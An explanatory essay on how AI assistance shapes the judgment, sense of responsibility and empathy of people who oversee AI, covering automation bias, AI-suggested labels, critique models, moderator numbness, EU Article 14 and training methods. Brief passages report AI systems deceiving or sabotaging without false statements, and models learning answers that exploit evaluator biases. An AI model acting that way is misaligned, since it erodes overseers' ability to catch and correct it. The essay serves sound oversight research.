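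The researchers name five causes. The first is distance, when a screen or a score comes between the professional and the person affected. The second is abstraction, when the case arrives already reduced to numbers and categories. The third is perceived inferiority, when the machine is right so often that people stop trusting themselves. The fourth is that the AI is another party to consult, which makes the decision feel less like one's own. The fifth is scapegoating, when people blame the system if something goes wrong.

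Distance and abstraction affect what people see, while the other three affect how they regard their own part in the decision, so the two groups may need different remedies. Showing the benefits reviewer the original message would address abstraction, but it wouldn't help much if she believed the AI had understood the message better than she could.

Interviews are good for discovering such possibilities, because professionals know things about their work that an outsider wouldn't think to test. But they can't show that AI changed anyone, because they include no measurement from before people used AI and no comparison group. And 22 people are too few to show how common a change is.

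People may also be wrong about themselves, as Green and Chen's participants seemed to be about how much weight they gave to risk. A doctor who says AI has made her more distant may be right, or the cause may be her years in a busy hospital.

The word "trait" suggests a lasting change, but some of these causes could affect people only while they are using the AI. A doctor may feel distant from a patient while looking at a risk percentage and close to him again at the bedside. According to the newsletter, the interviewees gradually lost their judgment in "a hundred reasonable" moments, but interviews alone can't establish that.

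### Who gets the blame?

Blaming the AI protects a professional's reputation only if other people accept the excuse. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that they may not. In four experiments, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't show which member was at fault.

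Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more responsibility for the employee. In all four experiments, they assigned the employee more responsibility when the other team member was an AI. In the fourth, some participants judged an employee called Jo, while others imagined being the employee.

| Who was the employee? | Teamed with an AI | Teamed with a colleague |
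|---|---|---|
| Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Nyilasy and colleagues think people put more responsibility on the human because they see an AI as less free to act. The AI has to follow its instructions, whereas a loan officer can question its recommendation or overrule it. In the second experiment, differences in perceived freedom accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. In the fourth, beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain the effect. The researchers didn't preregister the experiments, and all four used the same kind of workplace.

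In the fourth experiment, working with an AI rather than a colleague raised the employee's share of responsibility by about the same amount when the employee was Jo and when it was the participant. Participants went easier on themselves than on Jo by eight to ten points, whether the other team member was an AI or a colleague. These results don't support the conclusion that observers blame the human while the person involved blames the AI.

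Other research is less consistent. Hüholt and Szech cite Dong and Bocian, who found that people assigned AI more responsibility when they had done wrong themselves than when someone else had. They also cite Feier and colleagues, who found that people were punished less for a delegated task that ended badly if they had given it to a machine rather than a person. Observers may therefore accept "the AI did it" more readily when a person handed the task to an AI than when the person and the AI worked on it together.

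Still, a real overseer and an outsider would probably disagree about how responsible the overseer is. An outsider who sees a job title and a crashed drone doesn't have the overseer's memory of having seven seconds and one button. The overseer also has a self-image to protect. Participants who imagined working at the bank had no memory of the decision and nothing to feel guilty about, so their answers may not show how a loan officer would feel after turning down a real family.

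The studies also measured different things. Nyilasy and colleagues asked how two team members should share the responsibility, whereas Faas and colleagues asked how responsible people felt. For example, the benefits reviewer might rate her responsibility for a bad reply at 6 out of 7 if she had written it, but at 4 if she had only approved it. She could still say most of the blame is hers, because she doesn't think software can be blamed.

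The result from Schelble et al. is harder to reconcile because they also compared an AI with a person. But their participants had to make a decision, whereas the bank employees' mistake had already happened. An AI may make people feel less responsible while they are deciding and leave them with more of the blame afterwards. Faas et al. and Nyilasy et al. both warn that overseers could become scapegoats for failures they had little power to prevent.

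### Less control or less attention?

Schmidt's preliminary finding is that people with AI recommendations felt less responsible and more distant. Both feelings could have the same cause, so this doesn't show that one leads to the other. Neither feeling is a measure of moral attention, and none of these studies recorded how often people overlooked someone's needs.

Faas and colleagues' results are partly consistent with participants accurately recognizing that they had lost some control. Participants with one button had less influence over the drone during the first nine flights, and they said so. They also decided faster than the others, but they had only one action to consider, so their speed doesn't necessarily mean they were careless.

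The benefits reviewer, by contrast, can still rewrite any reply or forward a message to the hardship fund. If she feels that the AI has made the decision, she has misjudged her own control. It is uncertain whether this feeling also makes her less attentive, but research on accountability suggests that it could. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that holding people accountable for their performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice, or miss what it fails to flag, because they rely on it.

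However, being accountable to someone differs from feeling responsible, and people tend to check what they are accountable for. A reviewer accountable only for accuracy might check the waiting time twice and still miss the fridge.

Feeling more responsible could even lead some people to avoid evidence that they were wrong. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, describes two experiments in which 885 people saw an AI's decision and could then read an explanation of it. Most people wanted the explanation. Those who were more motivated to defend their existing views wanted it less, especially when the AI had disagreed with them, and moral decisions strengthened this motivation. A reviewer who has approved a hundred draft replies might likewise avoid a message that could show she was wrong to approve them, since the more responsible she feels for those replies, the worse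 that discovery would be.

An experiment could separate felt responsibility from control. All reviewers would handle the same messages, some of which mention an urgent need in passing. Half would send replies under their own names and half under the office's name. Within each group, half could change replies themselves, while the rest could only suggest changes to a supervisor. If named reviewers felt more responsible and noticed more needs than unnamed reviewers with the same control, felt responsibility probably helps reviewers pay attention.

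If reviewers felt responsible only when they had the power to change a reply, reminding them of their responsibility would do little good. It would also be unfair to reviewers who could only make suggestions, because they would be right to think the decision was no longer fully theirs.

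## What happens to the judgment of people who check AI behaviour with AI help?

So far the benefits reviewer has mostly dealt with one AI, the chatbot whose replies she checks. Many overseers now use a second one to help check the first. It may suggest a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", for them to confirm, or summarise a transcript too long to read, such as the record of an AI agent's afternoon of work. It may also critique an answer or flag a conversation that looks suspicious.

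AI developers want this help because people working alone are no longer very good at the job. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests at Google DeepMind, an AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of sentences from another AI's answers, while human raters working alone correctly judged 75.1%. The company's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes showing raters critiques written by a model. It also warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would leave little point in having a rater.

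### How an overlooked harm gets into a model

One family suffers when the reviewer misses the fridge, but a rater who misses something similar can affect everyone who later uses the model. Developers commonly use raters' choices between answers to build a reward model, which predicts how much raters would like an answer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) warns that if evaluators don't check carefully, a model might learn to give answers that look good to them but are flawed in a way that exploits their biases. Careless slips by individual evaluators partly cancel out, unlike an oversight that most of them share.

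Suppose raters compare two replies to the woman with the dead meter. The longer one mentions the hardship fund. Raters who notice the fridge always prefer it, while those who don't notice pick the shorter reply 60% of the time. If *n* is the share of raters who notice, then:

share preferring the reply that mentions the fund = *n* + 0.4 × (1 − *n*)

If half the raters notice, 70% prefer the helpful reply and training favours it. If only one in ten notices, 46% prefer it and training favours leaving the fund out. This reversal happens when fewer than one in six notice, even though none of these raters thinks a child's medicine should spoil. Real training combines many comparisons, so no single pair has much effect, but the same arithmetic applies to any kind of need that raters regularly overlook.

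### Following the suggested label

An AI that suggests labels could make such shared oversights more common if raters follow its suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how far 410 online workers did so. The workers read quotes from community conversations, most of them about COVID-19 in New York, and chose which themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each quote. Some workers labelled alone, while others saw labels suggested by an AI model, usually GPT-4.

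The majority choice of the five people matched 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and 81% to 87% when they could see its suggestions, depending on how the form presented them. All five chose a suggested label 8% of the time without seeing it and 28% to 38% of the time when they saw it. People disagreed less as they moved towards the model's answers. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

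The assisted workers were more confident and felt they understood the community better, but they were no faster. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they seem to have kept reading.

It is hard to say whether their labels were worse, because the themes have no official right answers. GPT-4 may have found themes that unaided workers missed. But the suggestions changed the overall results. Unaided workers found only four quotes in which people said they based their decisions on data, while workers who saw the suggestions as plain text found 19. A health department could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels about why people get vaccinated.

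The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored its answers from 0 to 1, with the score rising for right labels and falling for wrong ones. The same answers averaged 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. A benefits office that rated its chatbot this way could report a large improvement when the chatbot's answers to claimants had not changed.

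Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels matched an AI's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Both experiments used models that are now long outdated. Better suggestions would be more sensible to follow, but they would also give people less practice at spotting bad ones.

#### Hate speech and other hard cases

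Judging whether a post is hateful is quite different from sorting quotes by theme. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines images and text, annotators labelled posts with hints from a model. The same annotators then labelled 500 new posts without hints. Agreement among them was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers concluded that the hints had hardly influenced the annotators.

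That conclusion is too strong. The annotators had already worked with the hints, so they may have picked up the model's way of reading posts and kept using it. The figures also measure agreement among annotators, not agreement with the model, so the annotators' judgments could have moved towards the model's on average even if they disagreed with one another as much as before.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) instead compared annotators with a group consensus as they labelled events in ambiguous videos. Suggested labels did not move them away from the consensus, but did make them more consistent about where each event began and ended. In an earlier experiment, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), suggestions increased agreement and accuracy, and the student annotators still corrected many of the model's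 mistakes. So people don't always accept a suggestion, but these studies don't measure what happens when a model overlooks a harm that only a careful reader would find.

### When the AI is wrong

Overseers are there to catch an AI's mistakes, and their average accuracy can hide whether they do. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a rater who always copies it will also be right 95% of the time but will miss every mistake it makes. The more informative experiments measure raters' accuracy separately on the cases the AI gets wrong.

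In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counted. The fault in the chatbot's reply to the claimant is more like the last kind. Every sentence is correct, and the reviewer has to think about what a dead meter does to a fridge to see what is missing.

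Participants with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, but the researchers didn't assign those views, so something else about these people may explain the difference. The chance of a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Some participants had to correct every figure they rejected, and they rejected fewer. They let more errors through but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy did not fall. In the benefits office, letting an error through is worse, because a false alarm takes up a few minutes of the reviewer's time, while a missed need may leave a child without his medicine.

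#### Evidence or a verdict

The form of the help matters too. Jain and colleagues took 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker had low confidence. It was right about only 60.5% of them, so people had room to improve on it. Different groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did best, judging 73.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. They were more accurate than unaided raters when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and about as accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

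Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. The researchers had warned raters in several places that the information could mislead them. For the benefits reviewer, the equivalent of evidence would be the claimant's own sentence about the fridge, shown beside the draft with no opinion on whether the draft is good enough.

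When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of raters, those working alone judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Some had used AI help in between, so the improvement is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about deskilling. But the researchers didn't compare people who had practised only with AI to people who had practised only without it, and weaker raters may have dropped out. For these more experienced raters, the evidence no longer helped with sentences where the AI's confidence was low. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

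#### Looking for deception

Overseeing AI takes more than checking facts, since a system may deceive people or sabotage a task without saying anything false. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) included tests of whether people could detect deception or sabotage. More than 420 online workers took part, and the AI helper was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025.

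Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for difficult questions of many kinds. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came on questions where the AI's preferred answer was right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. So the suggestions didn't clearly harm anyone's judgment, but they helped little where the AI most needed correcting. Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

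Another kind of help split each question into smaller ones and passed the hardest parts to people. This worked well for long reading passages but did not help on any of the three deception tests. If a suspicious conversation was about gardening, the AI wrote questions about gardening but none about whether the other AI was behaving oddly. A summary of a long transcript could fail in the same way, by accurately describing what the chatbot and the claimant discussed but giving the reviewer no reason to wonder what the chatbot had left out.

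Xu and colleagues found that the majority vote of participants and the AI had almost equal overall scores on one set of conversations, at 83.3% and 81.7%. Participants were better at recognising attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at recognising technical threats. If people start to look only where the AI looks, they might stop catching manipulation that it misses.

AI help that sometimes misleads reviewers can still be worth having. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested it on court cases that defendants can lose simply by not responding. Assisted reviewers accepted some of the AI's mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. They generally did better than either the AI alone or unaided reviewers. More accurate review helps these defendants because those who never responded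 can't point out errors themselves.

### Critiques that find faults

A critique gives the overseer a specific claim to check, and there is fairly good evidence that critiques help. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), people who saw a model's critiques of written summaries found about 50% more flaws than people without them.

That figure matches OpenAI's work on self-critiquing models, but most of the flaws that assisted evaluators reported there came directly from the model's critiques. They took about as many flaws from the model as unaided evaluators found themselves. So if unaided evaluators found 100 flaws, assisted ones would have found roughly 150, about 100 from the model and only 50 from their own reading.

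People would probably have spotted some of the flaws the model listed anyway, so this doesn't prove that they read less carefully, but it is what we would expect to see if they did. The 50% gain is good news if the critiques cover the important flaws, but much less reassuring if the model misses some kinds of flaw and the evaluators have stopped looking for them.

In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an AI critic caught substantially more planted bugs in computer code than qualified people paid to review it. People working with the critic wrote thorough reviews with fewer trivial or invented complaints than the critic produced alone. Jain and colleagues are less impressed, noting that the combination did no better than the AI alone. On either reading, people helped mainly by removing bad criticism.

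A bug exists whether or not anyone cares about it. An AI critic trained to find bugs and factual errors might find no fault with the reply to the claimant, which contains neither. Someone would have to train it to check whether a reply meets the needs of the person who wrote in, and the training examples would have to come from raters who notice those needs.

### Moderators, testers and numbness

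Some overseers may lose sensitivity through repeated exposure to disturbing material, which has little to do with AI assistance. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on the mental health of people who test AI systems, cites research by Roberts and by Spence and colleagues in which content moderators, who view violence and abuse for a living, seemed to become emotionally desensitised as they adapted to the work. It also cites Steiger and colleagues, who regard a balance between sensitivity and numbness as an important protection for moderators.

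Testers, often called red-teamers, face something similar. They also have to play the attacker, so they may spend a morning thinking up ways to make a model give instructions for hurting someone, then reading what it produces. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) warns that prolonged exposure to disturbing material may contribute to lasting psychological symptoms, changes in personal beliefs and substance abuse.

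Numbness could improve or worsen a moderator's judgment. A moderator who no longer feels sick may read a threat more calmly and assess it better, as Bloom might expect. Or she may pass it as mild because she read three worse ones earlier that day. We can't learn which is more common from evidence about how moderators feel. Researchers would have to count the harmful posts moderators miss over time.

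AI help can reduce people's exposure to harmful material, for instance by removing the worst of it before they see it, but it can also increase that exposure. Suppose a moderator checks 1,000 posts a day, of which 20 are harmful. Her employer then adds software that removes most of the harmless posts, so 18% of the posts left in her queue are harmful. If she still has to check 1,000 posts, she now sees 180 harmful ones a day. Any numbness that follows comes from this exposure, which the software and the quota caused together. If her employer had cut the quota to 100 posts, she would have seen 18 harmful ones.

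Bad alerts are a different problem. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes concerns that automated moderation wrongly flags acceptable posts, especially about LGBTQ+ issues. Moderators then have more to review and less attention for harmful posts. This harm comes from the assistance itself, so it could affect moderators even when they see nothing upsetting.

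To separate the effects of exposure from those of AI help, we would need to compare moderators who see the same amount of harmful material with and without that help. If both groups became equally numb, exposure would be the likely cause. If the assisted group missed more harm, AI help would be the likely cause.

None of the studies described here measured overseers' empathy before and after sustained use of AI. The experiments on labels and critiques measured agreement, accuracy and confidence, usually over a single task, and the work on moderators concerns distress. Jain and colleagues did return to the same pool of raters, but they measured how well the raters checked facts. It is therefore an open question whether months of AI help make overseers less empathic.

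### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act directly addresses over-reliance but does not mention empathy. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of possible automation bias, disregard or reverse a system's output, and stop the system.

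Awareness is a modest requirement, since Jain and colleagues' raters had read repeated warnings and still followed wrong verdicts. The power to override is more substantial, given that the drone supervisors felt clearly less responsible only when the AI left them a single option. The clause on automation bias covers only the high-risk system's own output, not a second AI's summary or critique of that output, which the overseer could also rely on too much.

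These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act after delays to technical standards had made compliance harder than expected. According to the National Law Review, it moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the starting date is 2 August 2028. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

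The same regulation relaxed a duty to train staff. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The Act requires more than awareness for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. If both people use the same AI to help them check, their verifications may not be truly separate.

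### Twenty harmful transcripts in a thousand

Suppose an overseer reads 1,000 chatbot transcripts, 20 of which are harmful. Working alone, she catches 80% of the harmful ones, or 16, and misses 4. With an AI summary, she catches 65%, or 13, and misses 7. These numbers are invented, and a good aid could just as well raise her detection rate.

Her misses have risen by three quarters, but her manager may not notice. If she raises no false alarms, her overall accuracy falls only from 99.6% to 99.3%, because the 980 harmless transcripts far outnumber the harmful ones. She may also be working twice as fast.

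Now the manager adds a second reviewer, and the office acts if either of them flags a transcript. If each misses 20% of harmful transcripts, and their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2), or 0.8 of the 20. If each misses 35% with the aid, both will miss 12.25%, or 2.45 transcripts. The aid has made the pair's misses about three times as common, a bigger proportional rise than for one reviewer.

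Two reviewers who read the same AI summary are unlikely to make independent errors. If the summary leaves out a harm, both will probably miss it. In the worst case, they miss exactly the same harms, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first did not.

| Detection rate of each reviewer | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by two independent reviewers | Missed by two who overlook the same cases |
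|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 65% | 7 | 2.45 | 7 |

Two people who share a misleading aid could therefore miss more than one person working alone. In practice, their misses would probably overlap only partly. If those misses had a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers who each detect 65% of harmful transcripts would together miss about 4.7 of them, still slightly more than the single unaided reviewer.

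They would still agree with each other very often. Two independent reviewers who each detect 65% of harmful transcripts would give the same verdict on only about 55% of them, while two who miss exactly the same cases would agree on all of them. A manager who took agreement as a sign of careful work would therefore conclude that the aid had improved the reviewers' work. Beck and colleagues similarly warn that agreement can overstate quality when the same suggested labels have influenced everyone.

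The office would need a deliberate check to notice the decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 65% in the share of harmful transcripts caught, it would need about 138 harmful transcripts for reviewers working alone and another 138 for reviewers using the aid. If 20 in every 1,000 transcripts are harmful, that means reading nearly 7,000 transcripts for each group. Someone would also have to identify the harmful ones without relying on the same AI.

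## What keeps assisted people attentive to those affected?

A check like that could show the benefits office that its reviewers were missing more needs, but not how to help them notice more. The office could train them, or it could change how they work with the AI. Researchers have tested whether training changes how people respond to someone in trouble. Much of the evidence on working methods comes from tasks less like the reviewers' work, such as judging crimes, diagnosing written cases and rating products.

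### Coaching by an AI

In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) describe a preregistered experiment called Lend an Ear. They asked 968 American adults to comfort an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job or a parent. Each participant had three text conversations of about four minutes. Between conversations, one randomly chosen group got personal feedback from an AI coach, another watched two videos lasting 92 seconds in total, a third got both, and the fourth got neither.

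An AI model then scored three habits that help people feel heard and three that don't. The table shows the effect of each kind of training in standard deviations, compared with no training. A negative number means people showed that habit less.

| Habit | Videos | AI coach | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Acknowledging feelings | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
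| Showing understanding | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Giving unrequested advice | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.88 |
| Dismissing feelings | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.62 |
| Turning the talk to oneself | not significant | −0.22 | not significant |

Overall scores rose by 0.55 standard deviations with the videos, 0.98 with the coach and 1.26 with both. About 22% of people who had only the coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those who had no training. Practice without feedback therefore did very little, at least within one session.

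GPT-4o was both the coach and the scorer, and used the same principles for both, so participants may partly have learned what GPT-4o scores highly. To check, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 other people which of two conversations would make someone feel more heard. These raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point and 73% when they differed by five. The coach raised scores by 2.9 points on average. The researchers say an observer would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but their regression implies about 58% for a gap of that size.

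The experiment shows that people got better at expressing empathy, not that they felt more of it. The coach didn't try to change their feelings. Even "showing understanding" meant paraphrasing what the other person had said, which someone can do without understanding it well. Participants' ratings of their own general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. Kumar and colleagues conclude that many people feel empathy but don't know how to express it. That may be true, but people are poor judges of their own empathy, so the ratings can't show that feeling and expression are unrelated.

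The experiment also didn't test moral attention, because the AI announced its trouble at the start and participants didn't have to notice it themselves. Learning to encourage people to say more could still help the benefits reviewer find out what a claimant needs. But the coach also discouraged unrequested advice, and the claimant needs someone to tell her about a hardship fund she hasn't asked about. If the office copied this training unchanged, the reviewer might write kinder replies but still not mention the fund.

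The whole experiment took about 20 minutes, and the person in trouble was always an AI. The experiment therefore can't show whether the improvement lasts or carries over to real people.

#### Developing empathy or replacing it

Coaching is close to what Landes and Everett recommend. They argue that AI should help people develop their own empathy rather than replace it. In their view, a chatbot's sympathy is fake, but any empathy a person develops with its help is real.

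They think ordinary, undirected chatbot use is extremely unlikely to make people more empathic, because moral growth takes effort and chatbots seem to reduce the effort people make. They would instead build AI into training methods that already work, such as role-play. By their reasoning, a coaching session might help the reviewer, but the nearly seven hours she then spends approving drafts would not.

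Landes and Everett have doubts about directed training too. Trainees might learn only to say the right things, a possibility Lend an Ear doesn't rule out. Text also lacks faces and voices, though this matters less for a reviewer who works with written messages. The AI might teach a culturally narrow idea of good empathy, and the company behind it might encourage sympathy for itself or its products. They also worry that people will come to see empathy as something to buy by subscription. They argue that these problems could arise but don't measure how often they do.

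### Reading aloud and listening

Crafa and Scantamburlo designed "moral exercises" for people who oversee AI, drawing on how early monastic communities made decisions. They ran three pilots in 2024, with 13 employees of an Italian digital services company, 20 people at an AI ethics workshop and 15 university students. The employees considered an AI assistant their company was building, and the other two groups considered an AI tutor for students.

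Participants first thought about the system on their own and wrote down the recommendation that mattered most to them. They then sat in a circle and took turns reading their notes aloud without explaining them, while everyone else tried to write down exactly what they heard. Next, each person read out someone else's recommendation. The employees had four hours instead of 90 minutes, so they also discussed the recommendations in small groups and ranked them. They were told to look for isolated concerns as well as popular ones.

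Only the employees filled in a questionnaire, and they rated the exercise 4.2 out of 5 on average for stimulating ethical reflection. All of them gave the top score to the statement that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. They valued the careful listening but found it hard, and many reduced what they heard to keywords. The workshop participants tended to use stock phrases such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suggest that these participants were less personally engaged than the employees, who were discussing a tool they might have to use.

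These pilots had no control group, didn't test what participants noticed before and after, and didn't measure whether any effect lasted. The researchers moderated the sessions themselves. They acknowledge that the effect on people is difficult to measure, and think the exercises need to become a regular practice to make a real difference. Even when everyone is heard, the group may set aside an unusual concern. One student would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group favoured shared concerns such as privacy.

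The benefits office could adapt the method by having a reviewer read a claimant's message aloud while colleagues write down what the claimant says, before anyone discusses the reply. This would make it harder to skim past the mention of the fridge. This is an extrapolation, because the pilots dealt with plans for software, not individual people's cases.

### Turning away from the screen

Some of the Geneva researchers who filmed different ways of using a computer in front of patients had earlier tried to teach doctors better habits. *Learning to use electronic health records* (Lanier, Dominicé Dao and colleagues, 2017) describes a three-month course offered to 27 residents (doctors in training), 17 of whom took part. Working in pairs with a teacher, the residents watched videos of their own consultations and role-played difficult moments. They learned to tell patients when they were turning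 to the computer, and to stop using it when patients expressed emotions or raised psychosocial problems.

The researchers analysed the first ten minutes of 73 consultations filmed before the course and 69 filmed about three weeks after it. The table shows the percentage of each kind of talk that took place while the doctor was using the computer.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Times the doctor announced computer use, per consultation | 0.77 | 1.80 |
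| Computer use during all talk | 27.9% | 30.4% |
| During talk about medical conditions and treatment | 28.5% | 30.6% |
| During psychosocial talk | 24.5% | 10.5% |
| During emotional talk | 21.2% | 25.5%, not significant |
| During talk about lifestyle | 25.5% | 24.8%, not significant |

After the course, the residents used the computer slightly more overall, but less than half as much when the conversation turned to psychosocial problems. (The paper's abstract gives 9.8% instead of 10.5% for the later figure.) The course had also covered emotional talk, but they didn't use the computer less then, perhaps because a feeling is harder to recognise than a change of topic.

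The study had no control group, so the residents may have improved through experience alone. They also knew they were on camera. The statistical tests treated about 29,000 remarks as independent, although the remarks came from only 17 doctors and their patients, so the results are less certain than they look.

Still, the researchers observed real consultations and found a change three weeks after the course had ended, which is stronger evidence than the coaching experiment or the moral exercises provide. Each pair of residents received two to four hours of coaching. An AI scribe could also reduce typing, but it wouldn't teach doctors when to look up from the screen.

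### Forming a view first

A reviewer could decide what a claimant needs before she sees the AI's draft. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order with judgments of guilt. Participants read witness statements about crimes and saw a fictitious AI's verdict, which contradicted the statements in a third of cases. Some judged each defendant before seeing the verdict and others afterwards.

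In the first experiment, with 150 people, 66% of those who judged first were right about the case that the AI got wrong, compared with 37% of those who had already seen its verdict. But the people who had judged first then had to confirm or change the AI's verdict, and only 43% of them got this final answer right, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. Few people accepted the AI's wrong verdict outright, and most of those who answered incorrectly chose a "medium" probability of guilt.

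A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, had a similar result. Judging before seeing the AI's answer therefore kept the AI from influencing people's first answer, but not their final one. To benefit from this, the office would have to keep the reviewer's first answer and ask someone else to examine any disagreement with the AI, as Agudo and colleagues suggest. They also cite a report that officials in Catalonia, who see a risk tool's assessment of a prisoner before giving their own, disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time.

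Judging before consulting an AI can take longer and be less accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult an AI either before or after diagnosing written cases themselves. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who diagnosed first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Doctors without AI scored 75%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who diagnosed first. After excluding six doctors who didn't follow the instructions, the researchers also found that diagnosing first took 92 seconds longer per case.

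The AI scored 87% on its own, so these doctors often had good reason to follow it. A reviewer has less reason to follow an AI that regularly misses urgent needs. The researchers also saw signs that the doctor's answer, which the AI received with the case, influenced the AI's supposedly independent opinion. An office that wanted two separate opinions would have to get the AI's before showing it the reviewer's.

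#### The message before the summary

Some direct evidence supports reading the original before the summary, but it concerns shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products, each with an AI summary and four customer reviews. The researchers had altered some summaries to contradict the reviews.

The summary shifted people's opinion of a product by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when they read it first, compared with 0.39 when they had already read the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. People often didn't realise how much the summaries had affected them. In about 28% of cases, a summary influenced someone more than the reviews did, but the person ranked the reviews as more helpful.

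This suggests that the reviewer should read the claimant's message first. If she has already noticed the fridge, a summary that leaves it out is less likely to mislead her. This is an inference from an experiment that tested opinions of cameras and bin bags. Participants also had to read both sources, but reviewers in a hurry might skip the message.

Reading the original also takes some of the time a summary saves. If it adds two minutes to the three the reviewer now spends on each message, she can handle 80 messages a day instead of 133. If her manager keeps the quota at 133, she will probably scroll to the end and click without reading. The quota therefore has to be lowered when the order of reading changes.

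### Leaving the person something to do

The direct evidence for editing a draft instead of accepting it is that people rated their compassion for an imagined friend higher after editing an AI's message than after copying one. Research on learning offers indirect support. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone. Their later skill depended more on how much independent reasoning they had kept doing than on how often they had asked. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which an AI tutor that gave hints instead of full solutions did not lower students' scores on later exams taken without AI.

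In the office, the equivalent of a hint might be to show the reviewer a question instead of a finished reply, such as whether anyone in the household has an urgent need. Nobody in these experiments was looking after a claimant, so the benefit to claimants is inferred. Answering the question would also take longer than approving a draft. Just requiring reviewers to edit the draft might achieve little, because a busy reviewer can comply by changing "Dear" to "Hello".

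Overseers also need real choices, since the drone supervisors felt clearly less responsible when the AI left them only one option. It is again an inference that having choices would make them more attentive, and people don't always choose well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases. More detailed displays of the advice changed how often people followed it, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

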